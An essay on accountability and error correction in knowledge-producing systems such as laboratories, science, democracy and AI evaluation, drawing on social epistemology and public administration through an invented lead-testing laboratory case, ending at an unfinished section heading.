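# Accountability and error correction in systems that produce knowledge

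## What a knowledge-producing system is, and what it means to hold one to account

Science, auditing, accident investigation and the testing of artificial intelligence (AI) are organised ways of finding out what is true. In each of them, people rely on work they did not do and could not easily repeat, and false results sometimes get through and other people act on them. Social epistemology and public administration both address how far such systems depend on institutions that find and correct errors, and whether those institutions must answer to anyone outside. Social epistemology is the branch of philosophy concerned with how people pursue truth with the help of others. Scholars of public administration have worked out what accountability consists of.

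An invented case shows what correcting an error involves. A laboratory tests household tap water for lead, against a legal limit of 10 micrograms per litre. Each morning its staff calibrate the measuring instrument with a bottle of solution labelled 10 micrograms per litre. Over some months water evaporates through a loose cap, and the solution strengthens to 12.5. The staff still enter it as 10, so every reading comes out a fifth too low. Tap water with 12 micrograms per litre reads as 9.6, and the household receives a certificate saying its water is within the limit.

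Error correction has three steps: detection (noticing that something is wrong), diagnosis (finding the cause) and repair (fixing both the result and the process behind it). Each can fail on its own. Detection fails when the laboratory's staff take the daily check sample from the calibration bottle, because it then reads 10, as the label predicts. A reference solution from another supplier would have read 8. If someone buys one and sees the 8 but blames an ageing lamp in the instrument, diagnosis fails, and the staff replace the lamp, recalibrate with the old bottle and go on issuing low readings. Repair can fail even after a technician traces the trouble to the bottle and opens a fresh one. New readings are then right, but if nobody recalls the old certificates, some families go on drinking the water. If the laboratory recalls every certificate but leaves the caps loose, the next bottle will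 evaporate too.

There is also the lucky ending, in which the old bottle simply runs out. Accuracy returns, although nobody has detected or diagnosed anything.

Only the people around the instrument can explain any of this. In *"Analytic Social Epistemology" and the Epistemic Significance of Other Minds*, Goldberg (2013) compares reading a thermometer with asking someone the temperature. Trust in the thermometer is only as good as the reader's grounds for it, such as its track record or the maker's reputation. Someone who asks a person also depends on how competently that person chooses a source, reads it and reports the reading. The household with the certificate depends in this way on a chain of people, including whoever last closed the cap. The system to assess is therefore the laboratory, including its staff, suppliers and routines.

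### Judging a system by the truth and error it produces

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman gave this kind of assessment its standard form. A social epistemic system, to paraphrase Goldman's *Systems-oriented social epistemology*, is a set of people, practices and institutions that affects how many true and false beliefs its members and users end up with. The water laboratory is one such system, and so is a court. In *Why social epistemology is real epistemology*, Goldman (2009) treats trial systems as social epistemic systems and asks which of them tend to produce the most accurate verdicts.

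His test measures only results of that sort. In *Foundations of social epistemics* (1987), Goldman proposed judging social procedures by their tendency to foster true belief. He rejected three rival standards: conformity to a community's own norms (relativism), the agreement a practice produces (consensualism), and the approval of experts (expertism). The laboratory's staff could follow their own rules, agree about every reading and have the senior chemist's signature, yet still be wrong about the 12 micrograms in the water.

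Not everyone accepts truth as the standard. From the 1970s the "Strong Programme", a school in the sociology of science, held that whether a belief is true should play no part in explaining why scientists hold it, and some of its members denied that any norms of rationality apply independently of local culture. *Social Epistemology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001, revised 2015) replies that the school's own historical studies use the empirical methods whose authority they put in doubt. A simpler reason to side with Goldman here is that "error correction" has no meaning without some notion of a result being wrong.

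The test compares how often a trial system reaches accurate verdicts with how often an alternative would, so a system can pass while making many mistakes, provided the available alternatives make more. The test is hard to apply because nobody can count a court's false verdicts, or a laboratory's false certificates, without a separate and better way to establish the facts, so a system may be highly reliable without anyone being able to know it.

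Reliability here means the share of a system's accepted results that are true, on the questions it is meant to answer. A high share can hide a high error rate among the unsafe samples. Suppose the laboratory tests 1,000 samples, of which 100 are over the limit. Thirty of those are over by so little (between 10 and 12.5 micrograms) that the faulty calibration puts them under it. The laboratory gets the other 970 right, so it is 97 per cent reliable, but it certifies the water as safe for 30 of the 100 households whose water is unsafe.

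Goldman's own measure, from his book *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), is finer because it scores how close each person's degree of belief comes to the truth. Suppose every household starts undecided, at 0.5, on whether its water is over the limit, and a certificate moves it to 0.9 or 0.1. A correct certificate brings the household 0.4 closer to the truth, and a false one moves it 0.4 further away. The average gain across the 1,000 households is 0.376, compared with 0.4 for a laboratory with a sound bottle, so the 30 families with false certificates barely affect the score. Counting a missed danger as worse than a false alarm requires a further judgement about how bad each error is, as when people consider it worse for a court to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one.

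The reliability of the system is also different from the correctness of one result. Water with 30 micrograms reads as 24 on the drifted instrument and still rightly fails, so a broken process can give a correct verdict. A sound laboratory will occasionally contaminate a vial and get a wrong result. Reliability can also change when nobody does anything differently. The staff's results were nearly all correct in the week they opened the bottle, and they got worse only because of evaporation. A good record is therefore evidence about the future only while the conditions that produced it hold.

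The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. This holds even if each voter's probability of being right is only 0.52. Majority voting is thus only conditionally reliable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia puts it. If the probability is instead 0.48, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong, and the vote count would not reveal the difference.

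### What accountability consists of

So far nobody can make the laboratory explain itself. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Much later work builds on this definition. The laboratory would be accountable in this sense if a state water inspectorate could require it to produce its calibration records, ask why the check samples came from the calibration bottle, find the practice negligent and suspend the laboratory's licence.

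Scholars have disputed the last element, the possibility of consequences, because some would settle for reporting and debate. Bovens includes it because it separates giving an account from a non-committal supply of information, even if no one ever imposes the consequences. These can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they need not come from the forum. For example, an ombudsman or audit office can usually only expose problems and recommend changes; parliament then presses the minister, who presses the agency.

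Several related ideas are mistaken for accountability but lack some part of it, and the most common is transparency. A laboratory that posts all its calibration logs online makes an account possible, but no particular body has to read the logs, and nobody has to answer to anyone who does. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, adds that whoever discloses information also decides what to leave out and how to present the rest.

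Responsibility is closer in meaning to accountability, and several languages, including French and Spanish, have no exact word to separate the two. The technician who left the cap loose bears some responsibility for the false certificates, and may feel it, even if no one ever asks for an explanation. In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens made a related distinction between accountability as a virtue, which is a praiseworthy readiness to answer for oneself, and accountability as a mechanism, which is an arrangement through which a forum can call an actor to account. The second concept is more useful for weighing evidence because an observer can establish whether the mechanism exists.

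Peer criticism only sometimes amounts to accountability. If a chemist publishes a note saying that a rival laboratory's readings look low, the laboratory is free to ignore it. The relationship becomes what Bovens calls professional accountability if the same chemist sits on the disciplinary panel of a professional body with binding standards. Much of science falls between these two cases.

Bovens's forum can also be inside the organisation. A laboratory director who questions a technician and can dismiss them is a forum in his sense, and he counts voluntary audits too. We use "outside authority" more narrowly, for a body that can demand explanations from a system that does not control, pay or appoint it. The inspectorate meets this definition, but an auditor hired by the laboratory does not, however thorough the audit.

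Bovens describes a "problem of many hands": so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders cannot tell who did what. In the laboratory, the habit of drawing check samples from the calibration bottle may predate everyone who now works there. In such cases, a forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or its head, or each person for their own contribution. The choice affects whether the forum finds someone to blame or the cause of the problem.

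Johnson considers actors who deny that they owe anyone an explanation. In her example, a manufacturer refuses to tell a citizens' group which chemicals it releases into the local water supply, arguing that no law requires it to. If accountability existed only when both sides accepted the obligation, the manufacturer could end it simply by refusing, which she thinks cannot be right. She prefers to treat accountability as a social practice. On this view, the dispute may be a sign that such a practice is forming, because repeated public demands can eventually create the missing expectation, and later the missing law.

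### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that knowledge needs accountability may be asserting any of the following.

- The correction claim: a reliable system must correct its errors.
- The institution claim: correction takes standing institutions, lasting arrangements that give particular people the task and the means of finding errors.
- The outside-authority claim: those institutions must answer to an outside authority.

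Each claim goes further than the one above it. Proof that laboratories with daily checks outperform those without would support the correction claim and perhaps the institution claim, but it would not affect the case for an inspectorate.

The word "must" is also ambiguous. It can mean that correction is part of the definition of "reliable", that no system becomes reliable without correction, or only that correction helps. Evidence is irrelevant to the first claim because it is a definition. One clear counterexample would refute the second. Testing the third requires comparing systems that have correction with similar systems that lack it.

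The definitional reading of the correction claim appeals to anyone who uses "reliable" to mean "deserving of trust" and thinks that a system unable to detect its own mistakes never deserves trust, however often it is right. Helen Longino's norms for scientific communities are close to this reading because they make criticism part of the idea of knowledge itself. If reliability instead means the share of results that are true, the claim can be tested, and one famous case is awkward for it. At an English agricultural fair, Francis Galton collected about 800 people's guesses at the weight of an ox. Few were close, but the average was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. Nobody had found or corrected any bad guesses; the errors had cancelled out. This is only a single result, however, and the average would have been wrong if everyone had erred in the same direction. A system that stayed accurate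 for years, under changing conditions and with no correction of any kind, would refute the reading that correction is necessary. Evidence that "corrections" introduce as many errors as they remove would count against the weaker reading, that correction helps.

Very few people would include standing institutions in the definition of reliability, unless they define a scientific result as one that has passed review. It is an open question whether informal correction works as well as institutions do. A suspicious household can send a second sample elsewhere, and a rival has a strong incentive to publicise a mistake. If fields that rely on customers, competitors and curious individuals find their errors as quickly and completely as fields with inspectors and reviewers, then institutions are not necessary for reliability, and if inspectors and reviewers add nothing even where they exist, then institutions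 don't improve reliability at all.

The claim about outside authority is the most open to challenge of the three. If a system had a long record of accuracy while its internal checkers answered to no outsider, that would show an outside authority isn't necessary. The weaker claim that an outside authority helps would lose support if experiments found that checkers who must answer to an outsider do no better than those who need not, or if there were cases of an authority bending findings to suit itself or a patron. Bovens gives reasons to expect both help and harm. On what he calls the learning perspective, the prospect of sanctions pushes officials to look for better ways of working, and public scrutiny of one agency teaches others. But he warns that too much control can turn agencies into "rule-obsessed bureaucracies" that reflect less on what they do. He found hardly any systematic comparative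 research on which effect prevails. He also lists benefits unrelated to accuracy, chiefly democratic control and protection against the abuse of power, which may justify an outside authority even if it doesn't change the share of true results.

The same questions arise about the developers and evaluators of frontier AI, who form a young and fast-growing system. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. AI evaluators are the people and organisations that test these models or review a developer's safety practices. Some are the developer's own employees and others are outsiders, including embedded evaluators, who work within the developer. Together, developers and evaluators produce knowledge about how capable or dangerous a model is, and governments and customers act on it much as the household acts on its certificate. *Architecting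 Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) makes a related argument about AI systems that themselves supply people with knowledge. Human experts owe part of their credibility to peer review, professional rewards for truthfulness and penalties for dishonesty, and on this argument technical improvements to a model cannot replace such institutions.

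## Arguments that reliable inquiry needs organised correction

In the late nineteenth century, Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher who also worked as a scientist for nearly thirty years, gave the classic argument that people are entitled to trust scientific method because those who keep using it will find and correct the mistakes it leads them into. A conclusion may be wrong at any stage, he wrote, but "the further application of the same method must correct the error". Philosophers call this the self-corrective thesis.

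Peirce had earlier compared science with other ways of settling opinion. A person can hold on to a belief by avoiding anything that might disturb it. A state can set up an institution to teach an approved doctrine and punish those who question it. Philosophers can agree on whatever seems reasonable to them. All of these produce firm beliefs, and Peirce granted that authority had done so on a grand scale. But if the correct doctrine is whatever the state teaches, the state can never find out that it has been teaching a mistake. Scientists can discover their mistakes because they let their beliefs depend on things that nobody's opinion can change. The comparison should also make us cautious about moving from the correction claim to the institution claim, because Peirce's main example of a standing institution exists to prevent correction.

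### Finding an error without being able to mend it

The thesis is easiest to prove for sampling. Suppose 10 per cent of the households in a town have water over the legal limit for lead, and an inquirer estimates that share from a random sample. The typical error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of households sampled. This is about 7 percentage points with 20 households and about 0.7 with 2,000, so continuing with the same method corrects the earlier error. Now suppose the samples go to the laboratory with the evaporated calibration solution. That laboratory wrongly passes 30 of every 100 unsafe samples, so as the sample grows, the estimates approach 7 per cent instead of 10 and appear more precise while remaining wrong.

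The American philosopher Larry Laudan made the best-known attack on the thesis. Laudan (1981), in *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis*, complained that Peirce set out to justify all of scientific inference, managed it only for sampling of this kind, and then wrote as if he had succeeded with the rest. He also pointed out that the thesis claims both that scientists will eventually refute a false theory and that they have a method for finding a better one. Laudan allowed for a weaker version of the second claim, as Mayo (2005) notes in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*. In this version, scientists need only be able to tell whether a proposed rival is closer to the truth, but someone still has to think of the rival.

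Researchers can detect an error in a theory long before anyone can correct it. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravitation allowed. Others confirmed the discrepancy and searched in vain for an unseen planet that might explain it, but nobody had a better theory until Einstein completed general relativity 56 years later, in 1915. More observations of Mercury would not have supplied the new theory.

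Peirce's defenders answer that he came to include the invention of theories in the method. Bakalis (2010), in *Philosophical and Historical Dimensions of Charles S. Peirce's Self-Corrective Thesis (SCT)*, shows that from 1903 Peirce credited self-correction to three kinds of reasoning working together: guessing at an explanation, deducing what should follow from it, and testing that by experiment. Bakalis illustrates this with the chemists who abandoned phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, after Antoine Lavoisier had worked through four hypotheses about combustion. This account makes correction part of the method but does not guarantee that it will succeed, and Bakalis gives up Peirce's further claim that inquiry must converge on the truth.

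Mayo's defence concentrates on detecting errors. On her reading of Peirce, a hypothesis has passed a severe test if the results agree with it and the test would very probably have exposed any error. By this standard, the water laboratory's daily check with solution from its own calibration bottle is worthless, whereas a check with solution from another supplier is a severe test. Peirce also described the much weaker habit of accepting a claim because nothing has turned up against it, which he called the "pooh-pooh argument". Laboratory staff reason this way if they trust their lead readings because no customer has complained, even though customers cannot taste lead.

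None of this establishes when errors will be corrected. Peirce's guarantee applies to the long run, and the British philosopher A. J. Ayer objected that being sure of the right answer after an infinite time is of no value to anyone. How soon correction comes depends on who repeats the tests and whether anyone publishes the results. In *Can the Behavioral Sciences Self-Correct?*, Romero (2016) simulated research communities that repeat experiments and pool the findings. The same statistical methods could lead to the correct estimate or away from it, depending on how the community was organised, so Romero concludes that self-correction depends on both methods and social structure. Bruner and Holman, in *Self-Correction in Science*, reply that he is too pessimistic about science, but their own case for self-correction requires a norm of truth-seeking and a commitment to developing new methods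 of inference. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis argues in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* that correction does not always happen by default.

### Popper and Longino on organised criticism

Peirce himself relied heavily on the character of the inquirer. His "first rule of logic", from 1898, is that to learn, one must want to learn and not be satisfied with what one is already inclined to think. Pelkey, in *Emptiness and desire in the first rule of logic*, observes that readers often mistake this rule for its corollary, "do not block the way of inquiry". The rule is advice to an individual, whereas the corollary applies to anyone with the power to obstruct inquiry, such as an employer or a government.

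In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the Austrian-born philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that science could not be objective if objectivity depended on the impartiality of scientists, who are often passionate partisans of their own ideas. He attributed objectivity to the public character of science, in which people with different prejudices criticise one another's work, and to the institutions that make this criticism possible, such as laboratories, journals and congresses. He thought that whatever impartiality individual scientists achieve is a result of this arrangement.

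To support this, Popper imagined Robinson Crusoe alone on his island with a laboratory and an observatory, writing papers whose conclusions happen to agree with those of scientists elsewhere. He denied that this would be science, because nobody but Crusoe could check the work, and he gave reaction time as an example of what Crusoe would probably miss. Astronomers used to time a star's passage across a wire in the telescope by eye and ear, and each had a characteristic delay. In 1796 the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, dismissed his assistant David Kinnebrook because Kinnebrook's timings ran about eight-tenths of a second behind his own, a real discrepancy that Maskelyne blamed on bad technique. Some 25 years later Friedrich Bessel compared several astronomers and found that they differed from one another in fairly steady ways, so observatories would have to measure the differences and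 allow for them. Without a second observer, Crusoe could take ten thousand readings and not notice his own delay.

This argument has a gap, however, because Popper shows only that Crusoe would be badly placed to notice an error, not that he makes any. Popper stipulated that Crusoe's conclusions agree with the best science elsewhere, so they are all true, and on Goldman's measure he is a perfectly reliable system with one member.

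Popper also said little about what makes criticism effective. Helen Longino, an American philosopher of science, addressed this question in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). She argues that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. People who share an assumption rarely notice it, so it takes a critic who does not share it to expose it. According to Miller's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2024), Longino reaches the strong conclusion that even an open-minded individual cannot get rid of all bias alone, and that a hypothesis must survive communal criticism before anyone's belief in it is justified well enough to be knowledge. Longino lists four conditions that a community must meet for its criticism to be effective.

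Reliable inquiry must have recognised public venues where criticism can appear. Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, compared a leading thyroid drug with cheaper versions and found them equivalent. She had no such venue for her findings because her contract let the drug's maker veto publication. The company blocked the paper until 1997, about two years after a journal had planned to run it.

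Reliable inquiry also requires uptake, meaning that people change their beliefs in response to good criticism rather than merely tolerate it. A channel for criticism can exist without uptake, as happened at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. From 2000, the analyst Harry Markopolos repeatedly sent the agency evidence that the investment manager Bernard Madoff was running a fraud. The agency accepted complaints, and its staff even examined Madoff's firm, but they failed to investigate the evidence fully. The fraud came out only when Madoff confessed in December 2008.

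Critics and defenders need shared standards too, or neither can show that the other is wrong. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found none, but Weber could reply that their instruments differed from his, and for some years physicists had no agreed test of which detectors worked. One remedy was to feed artificial pulses of known size into the detectors and compare what each registered.

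Longino's last condition is tempered equality of intellectual authority. The equality is "tempered" because she accepts that expertise should count for something. Prestige, money and political power, however, should not take the place of argument. In 1935 Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, aged 24, told the Royal Astronomical Society in London that a burnt-out star above a certain mass could not support itself against gravity. Arthur Eddington, Britain's most eminent astrophysicist, ridiculed the idea at the same meeting. Leading physicists assured Chandrasekhar in private that he was right but would not say so in public.

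People eventually corrected all of these errors, and Chandrasekhar received a Nobel Prize in 1983. The cases therefore suggest that correction is slow and difficult when one of the conditions is missing, but not that it is impossible. They are also a biased selection, since nobody can cite an error that everyone has missed. Longino's conditions also do not specify when a community may stop answering its critics, and a company that profits from doubt can keep raising objections for decades.

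### Dewey's democracy and Rauch's network

Governments also make factual mistakes, for instance about what a policy will do. In *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that democracy's great advantage lies in how it deals with such mistakes. She assesses three accounts of why democratic decisions might be good. Condorcet's theorem treats a vote as a single pooling of independent judgements, so it leaves out public discussion before the vote and any later discovery that the choice was bad. According to the "Diversity Trumps Ability" theorem, a varied group of problem-solvers does better, under certain conditions, than a group of the best individual ones, which is a reason to include many kinds of people. Anderson prefers the account of John Dewey, also an American philosopher, because it covers diversity, discussion and feedback after a decision.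 Dewey regarded a policy as something like an experiment, which people try and then revise when they see how it affects them.

Democracies can revise a policy only if news of its bad results reaches those in power, and for Anderson, regular elections, a free press, petitions and protest serve to carry that news. She defends dissent both before and after a decision, because a majority that treats the vote as final will not look for signs that it was wrong. One of her cases comes from Bina Agarwal's research on village forestry in South Asia. Committees made up largely of men closed forests to protect the trees, without providing for the women who gathered firewood there. Many of the women had to break the rules to cook, and the committees had cut themselves off from people who knew the forest well.

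Dewey remarked that the person who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it. Citizens are likewise good at detecting problems, but diagnosing and fixing them may take an expert. Elections are a crude way even to detect problems, because a losing government learns that voters were unhappy but may not learn which policy hurt them, or whether any did. Anderson's argument is therefore strongest for a combination of institutions, in which journalists and protesters supply the detail that a vote count lacks.

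Jonathan Rauch, an American journalist, extends the idea to everyone who establishes facts for a living. In *The Constitution of Knowledge* (2021), he describes scientists, reporters, lawyers and government researchers as members of a large network that tests claims. The network depends on two rules. The first is that nobody has the final say, so any claim may turn out to be wrong. The second is that nobody has personal authority, so a check counts only if others could carry it out and get the same result. People put forward an enormous number of claims, and the network accepts the few that survive testing.

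Rauch goes further than Popper by requiring members of the network to answer for what they assert. A reporter who invents a source can lose their job, whereas someone who spreads the same invention from an anonymous account usually loses nothing. Most of this accountability is to editors, colleagues and professional bodies, so it does not directly support the outside-authority claim. Rauch's comparison also does not isolate the effect of accountability, because professional reporters have training, paid time and editors who read their copy before publication. Any of these might explain why they make fewer errors than anonymous posters.

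### From correcting errors to having institutions that do it

Even if errors must be corrected, it doesn't follow that institutions must exist to correct them. Rivals and users might do the correcting if they gain enough from finding mistakes. Similarly, a city's residents get food every day without an office in charge of feeding them, because bakers and grocers each gain by supplying it.

Open-source software, whose code anyone may read, comes close to a test of whether reliable correction needs organisation. Its advocates used to say that with enough people looking, somebody would spot every bug. In 2012 the volunteers who maintained OpenSSL, a program that a large part of the internet used for encryption, released a version with a serious flaw, later named Heartbleed, which remained there for two years. The project received only about 2,000 dollars a year in donations and had one full-time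 developer. Security specialists at Google and a Finnish company, who were paid to look for such flaws, found it in 2014. Technology companies then set up a fund to support neglected software of this kind.

Whoever searches for an error does all the work, but everyone who relies on the result benefits, so each user has a reason to leave the search to somebody else. Rivals will still look for mistakes if exposing them can win customers or a reputation. The argument for institutions is strongest where exposing mistakes brings no such reward, as with routine readings and repeat experiments. Romero's dissertation, *The Social Epistemology of Scientific Self-Correction* (2016), therefore recommends a division of labour for replication, the repeating of earlier studies, so that it does not depend on individuals choosing to do it.

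A more basic objection is that a system can be reliable without correction. Reliabilists, who judge a way of forming beliefs by how often it leads to true ones, would call a system reliable if it got nearly everything right the first time, even if nobody ever corrected anything. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* applies reliabilism to AI, under which a model can give justified answers without understanding the truth, provided it reliably tracks the truth. Correction can also do harm. Suppose 999 of a laboratory's 1,000 certificates are right. If a second reader catches the one mistake but wrongly overturns 1 per cent of the sound certificates, the laboratory ends up with about ten false certificates instead of one.

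This objection succeeds against the strict claim that no system could be reliable without correction. A multiplication table, for example, is reliable without yearly inspection. To reach a conclusion about laboratories or sciences, defenders of correction have to add premises about the conditions in which such systems work.

One reason somebody has to keep checking in a setting like the water laboratory is that conditions change, as they did there when the solution evaporated. A single demonstration of first-pass accuracy in the week the staff opened the bottle would not have shown whether results were still accurate the following month.

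It is also difficult to know how accurate a process is. Two laboratories with error rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 issue certificates that look the same. To tell them apart, somebody must retest a sample by a method that does not share their faults. Strictly, this is an argument for testing rather than correction, because once users knew which laboratory was better, they could rely on it without correcting its errors. Philosophers disagree about how much a user needs to know before trusting a source. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, followers of David Hume require independent reasons to think a source trustworthy, while followers of Thomas Reid allow people to believe what they are told unless they have reason to doubt it. Even on Reid's view, a user is unlikely to find a reason for doubt if nobody checks the source.

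Self-interest is the strongest reason to have someone other than the producer do the checking. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they ran. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The discrepancy came to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured exhaust gases on ordinary journeys, and the company admitted the deception in 2015. A laboratory test that would have been accurate for an honest manufacturer gave false results because this one had a motive to defeat it. Errors of this sort are concentrated where they benefit the producer and nobody else is checking.

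These premises support a fairly definite arrangement in which people other than the producer are paid to check the work repeatedly, using their own methods. This is close to the definition of a standing institution. The argument holds for systems whose conditions shift, whose error rates are uncertain and whose members benefit from some of their mistakes, and it is much weaker for systems that lack these features. It does not settle whether the checkers must themselves answer to an outsider.

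### The same principles for AI research agents

AI agents, programs that pursue a task with little human supervision, now carry out and review research. These arguments have begun to influence proposals for organising such agents. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) sets out seven principles for populations of AI agents, drawing partly on Longino. He maintains that reliable collective results depend on being able to find and correct errors, not on eliminating individual errors. The reliabilist would dispute that this is true in general, but the added premises fit AI agents well, because nobody yet knows how they will respond to incentives and they can quickly build on one another's mistakes.

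Some of the constraints on human scientists have little effect on AI agents. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) argues that people accept a scientist's opaque reasoning, but not an AI system's, because reputation and sanctions constrain the scientist. As a substitute, it proposes making the agents' workflows observable. Törnberg adds that an agent has little reputation to lose because operators can copy or replace it. He would therefore hold the people or organisations that run the agents accountable, using records of what each agent did and which model it was based on.

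Under his principle of contestable authority, agents that act as editors and decide what enters the scientific record should hold that power only while their decisions prove sound. They should record their reasons, and authors should be able to appeal to an independent body. His principle of institutional correction treats publication as a provisional judgement. Agents would earn rewards for replications and well-founded challenges. When one of these exposed a mistake, the record would link the correction to all the later work that relied on the finding, much like recalling the old certificates in the water laboratory.

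The other principles support these two. Operators would earn the right to submit papers by providing adequate reviews, because everyone benefits from checking but few want to do it. Reviewers would judge whether a finding is sound separately from whether it is important. They would come from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and would record their opinions before seeing anyone else's. This independence matters because five independent reviewers who each miss a certain kind of error 30 per cent of the time will all miss it about once in 400 cases, whereas five copies of one model with the same blind spot may all miss it 30 per cent of the time. Humans would set the goals of the research and the acceptable risks, and would revise the rules based on how the agents behaved.

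Törnberg acknowledges that each device could fail. Operators might trade favourable reviews to collect credits, and promotion on past performance could concentrate power among established reviewers. An appeals body might share the bias it was meant to correct. He also warns of capture, in which a checker or an authority comes to serve those it is supposed to check. He presents the principles as hypotheses and proposes testing them on matched populations of agents that work under different rules, for example by giving them manuscripts with known errors and counting how many they find. Such an experiment would be hard to run on human scientists, because their institutions differ in many ways at once. Törnberg does not report results from any experiment of this kind.

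Törnberg has, however, set up MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents that puts five of the principles into practice and records its activities and decisions in a public log. The log is a form of transparency, but accountability in Bovens's sense would also require a forum able to question and judge Törnberg, who runs the journal.

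## Arguments over whether correctors must answer to outsiders

A profession can set up careful procedures for finding errors and staff them entirely with its own members. Scientific journals come close to this, since scientists edit them, review the papers and write most of the complaints. According to the outside-authority claim, such an arrangement lacks something essential because nobody outside the profession can make its members explain their decisions. Some people in this debate picture the outside authority as a court or an inspectorate, while others picture a government telling scientists what to find, so the two groups are often arguing about different things.

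### Why insiders may not be enough

In the spring of 2009 a series of small tremors worried the Italian city of L'Aquila. Many residents had a habit of leaving their houses after tremors and spending the night in the town square. Then a public official, with the apparent backing of a commission of scientists, announced that the tremors were lowering the risk of a big earthquake. The philosopher of science Heather Douglas (2021), in *The Rightful Place of Science*, writes that the seismologists on the commission knew the opposite was true in that region but did not correct him. A large earthquake followed and killed about 300 people. Douglas attributes about 30 of the deaths to residents abandoning that habit after the announcement.

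When prosecutors charged the commission's members, scientists in many countries protested that Italy was punishing people for failing to predict an earthquake, although the judge made clear that this was not the charge. The court convicted the members, and an appeal court later acquitted the scientists but not the official. Douglas blames the wider profession as well as the commission, because seismologists elsewhere were best able to see that the announcement was wrong but defended their colleagues. She writes that communities of experts under threat tend to "circle the wagons".

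The seismologists in L'Aquila at least had the knowledge to correct the official. An error that a whole field shares is harder to deal with, because nobody inside knows about it. In *It Takes a Village to Trust Science*, Gabriele Contessa (2022) gives the example of nineteenth-century physical anthropologists, who broadly agreed, more from prejudice than from evidence, that races differ innately in intelligence. The historian Naomi Oreskes has replied that in every such case some well-informed scientists dissented. But scientists rarely agree unanimously even on sound conclusions, as Contessa points out, so outsiders cannot tell from the presence of dissenters whether a consensus is sound.

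Contessa also doubts that scientists can fully regulate themselves while so many of them depend on private money. In most countries, businesses account for about 60 per cent of spending on research and development. In medicine, that money can bias a study's results, and it steers researchers towards drugs companies can patent and away from cheaper treatments.

Even an honest, well-informed checker makes decisions that affect other people. Suppose a sample of tap water reads 9.6 micrograms of lead per litre, the limit is 10, and the instrument is accurate only to within 1 microgram. The chemist cannot decide from chemistry alone whether to issue the certificate. The decision also depends on how much worse it is to let a family drink bad water than to alarm a family whose water is fine, and the chemist has no special expertise in that. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. Douglas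 argues that it arises whenever an expert decides that the evidence is good enough.

She therefore divides accountability according to who can judge what. Experts should answer to their peers for accuracy and to citizens for their value judgements. But citizens will need other experts to help them. A panel might say it cares greatly about a chemical's effects on human health and then rely only on tests with animals that barely react to the chemical, and most citizens would not notice.

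She proposes mild ways of making experts answer to citizens. An advisory committee should include people with different outlooks and publish its reasoning, including its values. Otherwise a politician can claim that secret advice supports whatever they already wanted, as she says Richard Nixon did in 1969 over a report on supersonic airliners. A private adviser answers indirectly, through the politician who chose them and who has to face the voters. In a commentary printed with the lecture, the philosopher Torsten Wilholt doubts that this is accountability. A committee member may share a citizen's values, but the citizen cannot question or remove that member. A private adviser whose politician loses an election usually has another job to go back to. In Bovens's terms, citizens are a weak forum for holding either kind of adviser to account.

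Wilholt does not want anything stricter, and his reason is what happened with lead in the drinking water of Flint, Michigan. In 2014 the city began drawing its water from the local river, and lead from old pipes got into the supply. Residents complained for more than a year, but the state regulator responsible for overseeing the city's water assured them that it was safe. The regulator also had the city drop two samples from its test results, one of them very high, which brought the measured lead level below the federal threshold for action. Residents eventually called in Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech, who helped prove them right, and the city went back to buying its water from Detroit.

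The Flint case partly supports giving people harmed by an error a way to force a hearing, because residents there had to find their own scientist. But the state regulator, an outside authority independent of the city whose water it oversaw, made matters worse, while Edwards, who helped uncover the error, had no authority.

Wilholt is more interested in what happened after the switch, when many residents believed that the water was not improving but Edwards could not confirm this. Some turned to a Hollywood actor and a businessman with a new kind of water-testing sponge, who alleged that the water was unsafe even to bathe in. The businessman later backed down. Wilholt argues that if citizens elected their experts, they could not hold the experts to account for their values without also holding them to account for their results, and an expert could lose office for an accurate but unwelcome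 reading.

A household in Flint also had to decide whose readings to believe. Contessa thinks it unreasonable to expect ordinary people to judge each expert for themselves, since they lack the time and training. Agreement among experts is not a sufficient guide, because astrologers agree about some things too. He thinks people's trust in science depends largely on their society and the groups they belong to, so the way to improve it is to strengthen what he calls society's "socio-epistemic infrastructure" while making science itself more trustworthy.

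An inspectorate could be part of that infrastructure. A household that cannot read a calibration log may still have good reason to rely on the laboratory if it knows that a competent inspector reads the log and can suspend the laboratory's licence. How good that reason is depends on how sound the inspectorate is. An outside authority is also only one option among several, since reducing researchers' dependence on company money would fit Contessa's account too.

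### Polanyi's scientists without a superior

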